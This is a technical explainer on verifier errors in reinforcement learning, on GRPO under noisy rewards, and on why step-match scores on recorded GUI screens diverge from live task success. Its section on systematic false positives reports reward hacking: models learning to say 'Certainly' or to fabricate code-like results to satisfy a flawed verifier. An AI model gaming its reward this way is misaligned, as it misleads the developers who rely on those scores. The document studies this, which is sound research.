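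A mathematical response is also complete when the program checks it, so a model that makes a slip and corrects it later still earns the reward. A computer task spans several screens, and a reward for single actions can't give credit for a detour that the agent would have recovered from. It also can't withhold credit from a matching click that the agent wouldn't have known how to follow up.

The most important difference is that an answer checker tests a result, while the reward on recorded screens tests how closely the agent's behaviour matches one person's. This difference comes from the method of checking, not the subject. A live environment that inspects the final state of GitLab also tests a result, and a mathematics reward that compared each line with a reference solution would penalise valid alternatives.

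### Answer checkers make mistakes too

Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They could treat 3 hours and 180 minutes, or 0.5π and 90°, as different answers. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

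In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that one rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected, can be lower than this share of rejections. If a model gives 800 correct and 200 wrong answers, and the checker rejects all the wrong ones and 80 of the correct ones, the false-negative rate is 10%, but 29% of the rejections are mistakes. Xu and colleagues also found that false negatives made up about 20% of the responses sampled during training. Early in training, the checker found no correct response for half of the problems, while two language models that reviewed the same responses found none for 35%. For the 15% of problems where only the language models found a correct response, the false negatives left GRPO with nothing to learn from.

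Many of these errors have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one configuration, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop could cause an accepted answer to be rejected. Xin also found predictable false positives in one checker, which allowed a relative error of 0.01% and therefore accepted every answer that was off by one once the reference reached 10,000.

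Language models used as verifiers can recognise more equivalent answers, but they often accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, and three of the results they report show how much the balance varies:

| Verifier | Tested on | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
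| Language model as verifier | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | Sets with artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The first two rows come from Cai and colleagues (2025) and the third from El Mansouri and colleagues (2026).

A checker that combines rules with a language model can get some of the benefits of both. Huang and colleagues used a language model only when the rules had rejected an answer, and the trained policy's average score rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. But when they fine-tuned the verifier to be more accurate, the policy learned to exploit it. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how reliable it will be as a training reward.

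### When does a faulty reward still teach the right thing?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a simple test. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of good outputs that the verifier accepts, and let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Their difference is

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one that accepts outputs regardless of quality has $J = 0$. The three verifiers in the table have values of about 0.90, 0.50 and 0.59.

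In the simplest case, every output is either good or bad. Let $b$ be the probability that the policy produces a bad one. The average reward $m$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ are

$$m = (1-b)\,\mathrm{TPR} + b\,\mathrm{FPR}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

With large groups, the average advantages of good and bad outputs under GRPO, and the gap between them, are

$$A_{\text{good}} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR} - m}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - m}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

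Now let a single adjustable number $z$ control the policy, with $b = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that raising $z$ makes bad outputs more likely. The update weights each output's advantage by how much $z$ affects the logarithm of its probability. That effect is $1-b$ for a bad output and $-b$ for a good one. Averaging over the outputs gives the push on $z$:

$$b\,(1-b)\,A_{\text{bad}} - (1-b)\,b\,A_{\text{good}} = -b(1-b)\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

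A small change in $z$ changes $b$ by $b(1-b)$ times as much. With a learning rate $\eta$, the probability of a bad output therefore changes over time at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[b(1-b)]^2$$

Apart from the minus sign and $J$, everything on the right is positive, so bad outputs become rarer if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. The size of $J$ mainly affects how fast this happens. When half the outputs are bad and the verifier errs 25% of the time in each direction, $J$ is 0.5 and the policy improves half as fast as it would with a perfect verifier.

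Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. They flipped correct rewards at random and, like many teams that train on mathematics, used no KL penalty. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training, and these shares after 1,410 updates:

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
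| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory. In the two runs with $J = 0.3$, false positives also did more damage than false negatives. The formula suggests that this is because 87.2% of outputs are bad, so frequent false positives make the rewards vary more. $J/\sigma$ is then 0.68, compared with 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives.

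The noisy runs were still behind when the experiment ended, so it doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up. Other results suggest that $J$ doesn't fully capture the effect of noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. They also report that the natural false negatives in Xu and colleagues' experiments lowered the final score from 54.46 to 51.82.

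### What if the reward always rejects the same valid action?

The derivation assumes that every good output has the same chance of acceptance, which is false for the two valid clicks on the GitLab page. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, among outputs of the same true quality, it doesn't depend on the task or the output, and systematic if it does. Rejecting every click on the search bar is a systematic error.

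A simplified GitLab page with three possible actions shows the difference. Suppose the policy clicks "Issues" 10% of the time, the search bar 80% and a wrong button 10%, so 90% of its actions are valid. The reward accepts one ninth of the valid actions and no wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.11 and the theory predicts slow improvement.

If each action has its own adjustable score, the softmax function can turn the scores into positive probabilities that sum to 1. With large groups, the "Issues" click has an advantage of +3 and each of the other two actions has −0.33. The push on each score is the advantage times the action's probability, or +0.30 for "Issues", −0.27 for the search bar and −0.03 for the wrong button. The search bar's score drops most because the policy chooses it most often. Some of the probability the search bar loses goes to the wrong button.

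The table shows five updates with a learning rate of 1. For comparison, the last column uses a reward that rejects either valid action with probability 8/9, which gives the same starting $J$.

| Updates | "Issues" | Search bar | Wrong button | Valid actions in total | Valid actions with random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 16.0% | 72.6% | 11.5% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
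| 2 | 26.6% | 60.9% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 44.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 26.8% | 9.8% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 14.5% | 6.6% | 93.4% | 92.2% |

The average reward, which here equals the probability of clicking "Issues", rises throughout. But the policy gets worse for two updates, even though $J$ is positive. The average reward is still a lower bound on how often the policy acts validly, but it can rise while that frequency falls.

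As the policy then abandons the search bar, fewer of its valid actions are rejected, and $J$ rises from 0.11 to 0.85. Under random rejection, $J$ stays at 0.11. So a systematic false negative doesn't have to ruin training, but the policy avoids it by giving up a valid action. This matters if another version of the site has no side menu.

The policy would lose some variety even with a perfect reward. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO without a KL penalty tends to concentrate on whichever good output was most common at the start. Here that output would be the search bar, and the policy would converge on it without the temporary decline.

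The decline also depends on the starting point. If $a$, $s$ and $w$ are the probabilities of "Issues", the search bar and the wrong button, valid actions become rarer only when

$$s^2 > a(1-a) + w(1-w)$$

At the start of the example, this is 0.64 against 0.18. A policy that clicks "Issues" 60% of the time and the search bar 30% of the time would improve from the first update. Imitation training on the same recordings probably makes the example's more extreme starting point uncommon. At that starting point, 43% of real groups of eight would also contain no match, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

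Egashira and colleagues found a similar workaround when they trained two small models on sums of long decimals and rejected every correct answer written in English. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy recovered after a delay. Changing the language doesn't change the answer to a sum, but in on-screen tasks the accepted alternative is a different action, which may be harder to carry out or lead to a harder next step. If the verifier rejects everything in a domain, models have no accepted alternative to learn from there.

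Systematic false positives were more dangerous. When the verifier accepted any output containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving early. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. The initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. In another test, Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers close to the true value, then halved the range by accepting only those on one side. The verifier made fewer errors at first, but the resulting model was worse, probably because the verifier rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

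On recorded screens, the closest equivalent is a wrong label, which makes $J$ negative on the mislabeled screen even if $J$ is positive across the dataset.

Reward errors that don't average out on one screen may still average out across many. Suppose that on similar pages 70% of demonstrators use the side menu and 30% use the search bar. If the policy treats these pages alike, the two clicks earn average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, and the wrong button earns 0. With the same starting probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, the policy now chooses the wrong button less often from the first update. There is some evidence for this kind of averaging in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, so every response to those questions got the wrong reward. The model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors.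 But errors would average out much less if demonstrators shared the same habits.

### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the opposite problem, a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let $P$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and let $h$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then $P(1-h)$. If training raises $P$ from 60% to 80% while $h$ grows from 30% to 50%, the reward goes up but correctness falls from 42% to 40%. In general, correctness falls whenever

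$$P\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{dP}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong responses take a larger share, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. The reward is the same for all accepted responses, so it does nothing to stop the wrong ones from taking a larger share. In a simple softmax policy with one correct response, one wrong but accepted response, and one rejected response, the wrong but accepted response gains share whenever it is more common than the correct one.

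Training data alone can't in general show whether a verifier accepts wrong responses. The same verifier could be used in two possible worlds, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. It gives the same rewards in both, so the same random choices produce the same samples, updates and logs, and a monitor that sees only these records can't distinguish the two worlds. For the same reason, no correction based only on the records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the rejection of correct responses. Outside knowledge of the task can distinguish the worlds, for example by ruling out some answers as impossible.

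An audit supplies such knowledge by showing whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to add a correction to each update. They find the change that would make the audited errors less likely, then remove the part that would change how total acceptance grows. Probability taken from accepted errors therefore goes to correct responses. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the errors the policy produces and the correction is strong enough. Partial audits can also work if their correction points in a similar direction.

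They tested the correction on a small language model that had to replace digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The audits in this test were always right, which is hard to guarantee for more realistic tasks.

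The argument about indistinguishable worlds also applies to recorded screens. A click on GitLab's search bar earns 0 whether or not the search bar works, so the training logs look the same in both cases. Moya and colleagues note that when a verifier also rejects correct responses, total correctness can fall because the rejected correct responses decline faster than the accepted ones increase. This happens in the first update of the GitLab example, where the search bar loses 7.4 percentage points and "Issues" gains 6.0. Their audits cover only accepted responses, so they would miss the problem. On recorded screens, an audit would also have to cover rejected clicks, either by asking a person or by performing the click and seeing where it leads.

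## Does a higher step score mean more finished tasks?

The step score on a single screen can double while the agent becomes less likely to choose a valid action. Suppose a policy clicks the demonstrated "Issues" entry on the GitLab page with probability 0.3, the equally valid search bar with probability 0.5 and a wrong button with probability 0.2. After training, these probabilities are 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The step score has risen from 30% to 60%, but the chance of a valid action has fallen from 80% to 60%. Yang and colleagues give a similar example in which the step score rises from 20% to 40% while the chance of a valid action drops from 90% to 50%.

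If the first policy had instead moved to 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05, its step score would have fallen even though its chance of a valid action rose to 95%. Developers who use step scores to choose between models or checkpoints could therefore pick the wrong one.

### A lower bound on task success

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the step score to the task success rate. If $J$ is the probability that the agent completes its task, then under certain assumptions

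$$J \;\ge\; 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

The four quantities on the right are:

- $H$, the horizon, is the largest number of steps the agent may take.
- $M$ is the step score, the average probability of the demonstrated action on recorded screens.
- $\eta$ is the average probability, on the same screens, of a valid action other than the demonstrated one.
- $C$ measures how far the screens the agent visits differ from the recorded ones. If an agent reaches some screen at some step three times as often as that screen appears in the data, $C$ is at least 3.

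The chance of a valid action on a recorded screen is $M + \eta$, so the chance of an invalid one is $1 - M - \eta$. $M$ can be measured from the recordings, but $\eta$ cannot.

The proof has three steps. First, assume that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action, and let $E_t$ be the event that the action at step $t$ is invalid. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule called the union bound. So

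$$1 - J \;\le\; P(E_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } E_H) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} P(E_t)$$

Second, replace the screens the agent visits with the recorded ones. Let $f(s)$ be the probability of an invalid action on screen $s$, let $d_t(s)$ be the probability that the agent is on that screen at step $t$, and let $d_\mu(s)$ be the screen's share of the recorded data. By the definition of $C$, $d_t(s)$ is never more than $C$ times $d_\mu(s)$, and therefore

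$$P(E_t) = \sum_s d_t(s)\,f(s) \;\le\; C \sum_s d_\mu(s)\,f(s)$$

Third, the last sum is the average chance of an invalid action on recorded screens, which equals $1 - M - \eta$. So each of the $H$ steps adds at most $C(1 - M - \eta)$ to the chance of failure, which gives the theorem.

The bound is exact for the single GitLab screen. With $H = 1$ and $C = 1$, it gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 before training and 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 after.

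### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem requires the demonstrated action to be valid, so errors in the recordings can make the bound too optimistic.

Inferring more finished tasks from a higher step score also requires every failure to contain an invalid step. An agent might scroll down a long list, scroll back up to check something and run out of steps, although each scroll looked reasonable. Yang and colleagues count a task as complete in their AndroidWorld tests only if the agent also declares that it has finished, so an agent that reaches the right state and keeps going can fail too. One could call any action invalid if it leaves too few steps to finish, but then the validity of a click would depend on how many steps were left.

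The hardest condition to meet is that the agent never visits a screen absent from the data. If it does, the ratio behind $C$ has a zero in the denominator and there is no bound. "Screen" here means everything the policy takes into account, including the instruction and the history. If every demonstrator used the side menu, a click on the search bar produces a history that no recording contains. The condition therefore rules out the screen that click opens, even though $\eta$ counts the click as valid.

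Mistakes are less of a problem for the theorem than valid detours, because the proof would still work if it counted only the first invalid step of each attempt. The condition would then no longer cover screens reached after a mistake, but it would still cover those reached by a valid route that wasn't recorded. AndroidWorld also has its own tasks, whose instructions differ from those in the training recordings, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the live tests that Yang and colleagues use it to explain.

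### When one step is the whole task

For a task with one step and one valid action, $H$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0, and the theorem becomes

$$J \;\ge\; 1 - C\,(1 - M)$$

If the test cases also resemble the recorded ones, so that $C = 1$, success is at least $M$. Yang and colleagues use this corollary to explain why scores are easier to interpret in mathematics, where the whole response counts as one action and a program can check the answer. The inequality holds for any one-step task, even if several actions are valid, because leaving out $\eta$ only lowers the right side.

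Grounding comes close to this ideal. Yang and colleagues trained two models on 40,000 grounding examples and tested them on ScreenSpot-v2 and on ScreenSpot-Pro, whose screenshots have much higher resolution. Scores on both tests rose together and levelled off after about 200 updates, without the later decline they saw on multi-step tasks. This supports the idea that one-step training is more stable. Because both benchmarks use fixed screenshots, the results don't test the corollary's link to live performance.

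### Putting numbers in

With AndroidWorld's 20-step limit and $C = 1$, the bound is positive only if more than 95% of steps are valid. The table compares this bound with the earlier calculation, which treats mistakes as independent and fatal.

| Valid actions on recorded screens | Success guaranteed by the theorem | Success if mistakes are independent and fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 12% |
| 95% | 0% | 36% |
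| 98% | 60% | 67% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 90% |

The two columns differ because the theorem allows for mistakes that are spread in the worst possible way. If an agent handles 19 of 20 screens perfectly but always makes a fatal mistake on the other one, it chooses valid actions 95% of the time but never finishes the task. An agent that makes occasional mistakes on every screen can have the same average over screens.

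Yang and colleagues' largest model has a step score of 64.3% on high-level instructions. For the theorem to guarantee any success over 20 steps, the model would also have to choose valid but unrecorded actions more than 30.7% of the time. If that rate, $\eta$, were zero, the lower bound on task success would be −614%. The model completes 42.6% of AndroidWorld tasks, which is consistent with the theorem but can't be predicted from it.

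Even $C = 1$ is too optimistic under the theorem's definition. At the first step, the agent is certain to be on an opening screen. If the recordings are 20 steps long and opening screens don't recur, these screens make up a twentieth of the data, so $C$ must be at least 20. The bound then requires more than 99.75% of steps to be valid. A small change to the proof avoids this problem by averaging the agent's screens over the whole attempt before comparing them with the data. $C$ can then equal 1 when the agent visits the same screens as the demonstrators, and the rest of the proof still holds.

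The bound also gets worse as the step limit grows, because it counts every extra step as another chance to fail. It requires more than 93.3% valid steps for the 15-step limit on WebArena-Lite-v2 and more than 96.7% for the 30-step limit on Online-Mind2Web. But if an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the limit, allowing more steps can't reduce its chance of success and may let it recover from a mistake.

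The theorem is therefore useful for explaining why the two scores diverge, but not for forecasting success rates. Even when $C$ and $\eta$ stay fixed, a higher step score raises only the guaranteed minimum success rate, not necessarily the success rate itself. Yang and colleagues did find a roughly linear relation between the two scores across their own checkpoints, and it was closer with a KL penalty than without one. This relation is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it.

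### Comparing models by step score

Yang and colleagues tested several models on recorded Android steps and live Android tasks. The GPT models used a separate grounding model to find the coordinates.

| Model | Step score, AndroidControl | Task success, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 42.6% |
| GUI-Libra-4B | 62.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.8% | 34.8% |
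| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.8% | 40.9% |

GPT-5-mini has the lowest step score here but completes more tasks than Qwen3-VL-32B. One plausible reason is $\eta$. The GUI-Libra models trained on AndroidControl recordings and could have learned the demonstrators' habits, whereas a general model may more often choose a valid action that the demonstrator didn't. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, gives the example of the system's back action and an app's own back button, which can do the same thing even though a step score may count one as a mismatch. The table isn't enough to confirm this explanation, and some of the gaps are small. GPT-5's lead over GUI-Libra-8B is seven of 115 tasks.

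A step score can also understate the effect of a change in training. Yang and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning. Without it, the model's step score on AndroidControl's high-level tasks fell from 55.8% to 48.7%, while its success rate on AndroidWorld fell from 25.2% to 12.2%. On recorded web pages, the version without reasoning scored slightly higher, at 43.4% against 42.7%.

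### When the scores diverge during training

Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training agents on recorded phone and web tasks, with rewards for matching each step. The share of successful steps rose steadily during a single training run, but the share of successful whole tasks peaked and then declined, on both phones and the web. The checkpoint with the best step score therefore completed fewer tasks than an earlier one.

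The team thinks step rewards improve individual actions without teaching the agent to combine them into a complete attempt. They also point to differences between the training data and real-world benchmarks. In the theorem's terms, the policy may have moved probability from valid alternatives to wrong actions, as in the GitLab example, or it may have become less reliable on screens outside the recordings. The curves alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

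### Why mistakes compound

One mistake makes others more likely when it takes the agent to an unfamiliar screen, such as an empty results page after a search for the wrong phrase.

Suppose an agent on track has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. Over 20 steps, it spends an average of 2.0 steps off track. Over 40 steps, it spends 7.2, so doubling the task's length almost quadruples the loss. An agent that recovered immediately would lose only 0.2 and 0.4 steps. In general, an agent with a chance of error $\varepsilon$ at each step loses roughly $\varepsilon H^2/2$ steps over $H$ steps if it never recovers, as long as $\varepsilon H$ is small, and $\varepsilon H$ steps if it recovers immediately.

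*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no imitation learning method can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case. In states it has never visited, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads, so its choice is arbitrary. The proof relies on an environment built to make such choices damaging. Mistakes in ordinary software are usually less damaging, since clicking "Back" often undoes them.

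Recovery also explains why an agent can do better than its step score suggests. *UItron* (2025) reports that its models consistently had higher task success in live environments than on recordings, where one failed step fails the whole task. It attributes the difference to live agents being able to explore and correct themselves. Live agents also get credit for valid routes that would be marked wrong against a recording. The theorem doesn't account for recovery, which is another reason its guarantee can be far below the actual success rate.

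### The missing history

Recordings also lack the agent's own account of what it has done. Their history contains the demonstrator's earlier actions, all or nearly all of them correct, whereas in live use the agent reads a history of its own actions and descriptions, including any mistakes. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *UI-S1* that agents trained on recordings fail partly because they never learn to work from their own output.

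They tested this with a method they call semi-online reinforcement learning, which still uses recordings but keeps the agent's own reasoning and actions in the history from one step to the next. If an action doesn't match the recording, the method can substitute the demonstrator's action and continue. The reward for each step also includes a discounted share of the rewards that follow, which favours actions that the agent can follow up correctly. A discount of 0.5 worked best. If a full match earns 1, a matching click followed by two more matches at the end of a task earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The same click followed by an action of the wrong type, which earns only 0.1 for its format, gets 1.05.

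The results for one 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Step score, AndroidControl | Task success, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 52.7% | 14.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.1% | 21.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with the demonstrator's history | 59.0% | 15.7% |
| Semi-online reinforcement learning | 66.8% | 30.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then semi-online | 68.2% | 34.0% |

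Ordinary reinforcement learning on recordings raised the step score by 6.3 points but added only about one completed task out of 116. It had a higher step score than supervised fine-tuning but a lower success rate. The semi-online method improved both scores, but it changed the history and the reward together, so the table doesn't show how much the history contributed. Of the discounts Lu and colleagues tried, the one that removed future rewards gave the semi-online method its worst results.

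The same change to the history makes a better test. Lu and colleagues ran each model through recorded tasks with its own history, stopping at the first mismatch. Across models, this measure had an $R^2$ of 0.934 with AndroidWorld success, compared with 0.470 for the ordinary step score on AndroidControl. An $R^2$ of 0.934 means that a straight line accounts for 93.4% of the variation in success. The new measure still rejects valid alternatives, so its close fit suggests that the history accounts for much of the gap between these models. But the comparison covers a limited set of models, including Lu and colleagues' own, and may not hold for agents that behave very differently.

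Keeping the agent's history doesn't show it the screens its mistakes would have produced, because every new screenshot still comes from the demonstrator. *PRO-CUA* addresses this by training on screens the agent reaches itself.

### Adding live training

Because the scores diverged, Ant Group added a stage of live reinforcement learning after training on recordings. The agent attempts whole tasks on running phones and browsers. Its reward depends mainly on whether it succeeds, and is reduced if it takes an unnecessarily long route. Every step in an attempt receives the same advantage.

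*UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* gives AndroidWorld success rates after each stage:

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | After training on recordings | After live training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 39.0% | 45.3% | 59.8% |
| 8 billion | 57.0% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| 30 billion | 67.1% | 68.0% | 75.5% |

Training on recordings helped every model, despite the later decline in whole-task success. Live training then added further gains, especially for the smallest model. But the live stage also brought new tasks and much more computing, and no model in the comparison received the same extra resources on recorded data. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the combined recipe works, but weaker evidence about how much of the gain came from whole-task rewards.

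Live training doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar screens either. *HyMobileAgent* (2026), a report on a competing phone agent, tested the finished 30-billion-parameter UI-Venus-1.5 on 150 tasks in Chinese apps on physical phones. The model completed 9.7% of them, compared with 77.6% on AndroidWorld. The new tasks were harder for other models too, but Google's Gemini 3.1 fell only from 80.2% to 52.0%. The competing team designed the benchmark, so the result calls for some caution, although Ant Group had prepared UI-Venus-1.5 for more than 40 Chinese apps.

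## What does a KL penalty contribute?

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy, whether or not the change is an improvement. On recorded screens, the reward encourages some changes that make the agent worse at finishing tasks, so penalizing all changes could be worthwhile even though it also discourages useful ones. In mathematics, where rewards are more reliable, many teams have decided that the penalty isn't worthwhile and have set its coefficient $\beta$ to zero.

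### Why mathematical training often drops the penalty

The training recipe DAPO (Yu and colleagues, 2025) and several similar projects omit the KL penalty. According to *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), they do so because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning will diverge from its starting point anyway, and a penalty would hold back the change that training is supposed to produce. Omitting the penalty also reduces computation, because the training software no longer has to run the reference policy on every sampled output. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) adds that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result.

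DAPO has other ways to stop the policy from settling too early on a few outputs. Entropy is the usual measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. For two actions, it is 0.69 when the probabilities are 50% each and 0.33 when they are 90% and 10%. Low entropy is a problem because GRPO learns by comparing different outputs. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit of the clip. With the usual limit of 1.2, GRPO gains nothing in one round from raising a token's probability above 1.2% if it starts at 1%, while a token that starts at 90% never reaches the limit. Liu and colleagues use a limit of 1.4, which gives rare tokens more room to grow.

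Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA nevertheless keep a very small penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$). They say the argument for dropping it often applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas theirs could already write coherent reasoning. GUI agents are closer to this second case because they usually start reinforcement learning after imitation. When Liu and colleagues trained without the penalty or any other protection, entropy fell sharply early on. The penalty, the higher clip limit and an entropy bonus each reduced the fall, and the team combined the penalty with the higher clip limit.

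In long training, the KL penalty can grow until it dominates the objective and the policy almost stops changing. Liu and colleagues address this with a reference reset, which replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained. They made the first reset after validation scores had fallen, including a sharp drop on programming problems. They then continued training with the same settings, and the scores improved again. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's stored state, so the new reference may not explain all of the improvement.

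### Two bounds on drift

Yang and colleagues argue that GUI training needs the penalty because it limits the two quantities, $C$ and $\eta$, that separate the step score from task success in their theorem. They prove bounds on both $C$, the mismatch between the screens the agent visits and the recorded ones, and $\eta$, the average probability of a valid action that the recording doesn't contain.

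Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy on any screen, and let $\rho$ be the share of the data that the rarest recorded screen makes up. The bound on mismatch over $H$ steps is

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho}$$

The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality: if two distributions have a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. The absolute differences summed over all actions are then at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Each step of a task can therefore add at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ to the total difference between the screens the two policies visit, and $H$ steps can add at most $H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Because $C$ is a ratio with the recorded share in the denominator, the proof then divides this bound by the smallest such share.

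Dividing by $\rho$ makes the bound very loose. If each of the 40,000 recorded steps in the training data counts as a separate screen, $\rho$ is 1/40,000. A shift from 50–50 to 60–40 between two actions produces a divergence of 0.02. With that divergence, the bound allows $C$ to grow by 20 × 0.2 × 40,000 = 160,000 over 20 steps. But $C$ can't exceed 40,000, because no screen has a probability above 1 or a recorded share below 1/40,000. To keep the increase below 1, $\varepsilon$ would have to be less than a trillionth.

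A more direct argument needs neither $C$ nor $\rho$. The divergences at successive steps add up, so the divergence between whole attempts is at most $H\varepsilon$, or 0.4 in this example. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' task success rates then differ by at most $\sqrt{0.4/2} = 0.45$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, they differ by at most 0.10. Keeping the policy close enough to the reference to rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points therefore also rules out a gain of more than 10.

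All these results assume that divergence is limited on every screen, but training doesn't enforce this. The penalty only discourages average divergence across recorded screens, so the agent's behaviour on unrecorded screens can change without adding to the penalty. Penalising divergence on the screens the agent visits would address this more directly, but it would require running the agent to collect them.

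The other bound concerns valid actions that the recording doesn't contain. If the reference policy chooses something other than the demonstrated action with average probability $\delta$, then

$$\eta \le \delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

The bound is informative only if the reference policy already agrees closely with the demonstrators. Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model reproduced 44.5% of AndroidControl's high-level steps. If this score stands in for the average probability, $\delta$ is 0.555, and with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the bound is 0.655. The step score alone gives a tighter limit. After training, the model matched the recording 55.8% of the time, so it could have chosen other valid actions at most 44.2% of the time.

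Even a tight version of this bound would have a drawback. A small $\eta$ makes the step score a more accurate measure of how often the policy acts validly, but only because the policy rarely uses valid alternatives. On the GitLab page, a policy that always clicked "Issues" would have a perfectly accurate step score but would get no practice with the search bar.

For comparing two checkpoints, it matters more that $\eta$ stays stable than that it is small. Pinsker's inequality also limits its change:

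$$|\eta_\pi - \eta_{\mathrm{ref}}| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

This holds however often the reference policy matches the demonstrators, and it holds when $\varepsilon$ is the average divergence on recorded screens, which training software can estimate. If that average is 0.02, $\eta$ has changed by at most 10 percentage points. If the recorded actions are also valid, a rise of more than 10 points in the step score on those screens must include an increase in valid actions. This is a stronger theoretical reason to limit drift than either published bound.

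### The best policy under a penalty

Suppose the policy can set its probabilities on one screen freely. The penalised objective is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

and the probabilities must add up to 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for this condition and setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

$$r(a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

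Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives the penalised optimum, where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

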